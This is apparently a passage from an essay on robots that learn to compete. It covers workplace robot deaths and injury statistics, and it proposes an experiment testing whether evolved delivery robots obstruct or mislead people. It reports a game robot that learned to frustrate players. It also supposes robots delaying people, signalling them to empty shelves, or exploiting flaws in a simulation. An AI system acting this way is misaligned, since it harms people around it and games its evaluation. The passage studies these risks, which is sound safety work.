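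The robot had therefore learned to frustrate a person's efforts, and people enjoyed it because they had chosen to play. Nothing in its reward protected them. They were safe from hard blows because Yang and colleagues had set a conservative cap on the controller's output to prevent injury. The cap worked regardless of what the robot had learned to do in the game, which is a small practical argument for fixed limits.

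Competing for points differs from competing for a corridor, a charger or a place in a queue. A search found no experiment in which a robot that had learned to compete did so with people for everyday space or resources, though one may exist. The nearest example that Yang and colleagues mention is a study in which people competed with a "co-worker" robot for a cash prize. A robot that performed well slightly discouraged them, while they had a positive attitude towards one that performed badly.

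### Deaths and injuries at work

Robots have killed people without competing with anything. In the first such death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of them, and in 32 of the 41 a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

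Injuries are far more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims. About 85% needed only medical care or no more than a week off work. A fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, and may not have involved a moving robot. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period, which is encouraging, but that figure isn't adjusted for the number of robots or hours worked.

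Federal reports of severe injuries contain another 77 robot incidents from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyzes those reports and recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, as well as measures to reduce finger amputations.

These figures show no sign of emergent competition. Most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which do repetitive work and have no rivals. But the records would be unlikely to reveal such a case. Layne classified each death by details such as the type of robot, whether it could move about and whether maintenance was under way. Suresh and colleagues recorded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered. Neither scheme covers how the robot's controller was developed, so if a robot had learned to shove people aside and killed someone, the records would probably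 show only that a machine struck a worker.

Even finding the cases is difficult, because official injury codes have no separate category for robots. Both studies instead searched written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "autonomous". CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that a standard classification of robot injuries or risks would help investigators identify and monitor them. The classification would be more useful if it also recorded whether the robot's controller had learned or evolved, and what its score or reward had been.

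The counts also leave out most of the harms that robots at peace with each other might cause. They cover injuries to workers, so they would not include harm to a patient whose medicine arrived late because delivery robots had kept the lift to themselves.

### An experiment with people in the arena

To test whether the robots' cooperation extends to people, researchers would have to vary the robots' relatedness separately from whether people's losses count in the score. They could evolve small delivery robots in simulation under the four treatments below, selecting individual robots in each.

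| | Delays to people don't affect the score | Delays to people lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated robots** | Rivalry, people ignored | Rivalry, people counted |
| **Clones** | Cooperation, people ignored | Cooperation, people counted |

The robots and the people would need the same narrow corridor and the same shelves of parts. Each robot would have a lamp that everyone could see. All four treatments would have to include simulated people, because robots that never met a person would have no chance to evolve ways of exploiting one. The experimenters should base the simulated people on recordings of real ones, including people who are slow to step aside.

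The experimenters would then load the evolved controllers into real robots with capped speed and force, and pay volunteers for each part they carried through the same corridor. Cameras that were not used to select the controllers would record how long the robots held up the volunteers, how often a lamp led someone to an empty shelf, and how much the robots obstructed each other. The experimenters would compare these results with those of robots running a simple program that always gives way.

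Each evolved population should count as one result, however many people meet it. Four hundred volunteers tested against a single population would show only how that population behaves. With 20 populations in each treatment, as at Lausanne, and five volunteers for each population, the same 400 people would provide 80 independent results. Suppose the average delay varies between populations with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Comparing 20 populations with 20 others would give a standard error of about 3.2 seconds, so a true difference of 10 seconds would be easy to detect.

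If robots that are peaceful with each other are also peaceful with people, clones should delay the volunteers less than unrelated robots do, even when delays don't affect the score. If they are peaceful only with each other, clones should obstruct each other less but delay the volunteers at least as much. Counting delays in the score should then reduce them for both real and simulated people. If only the simulated people are delayed less, the robots have found a weakness in the simulation.

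With the caps in place, the trials with volunteers could not measure serious injury. To measure it, the experimenters could replace the volunteers with a dummy that records force, raise the caps, and run the same controllers again. If a population had seldom touched a volunteer but hit the dummy hard, its good record would have been due to the caps.
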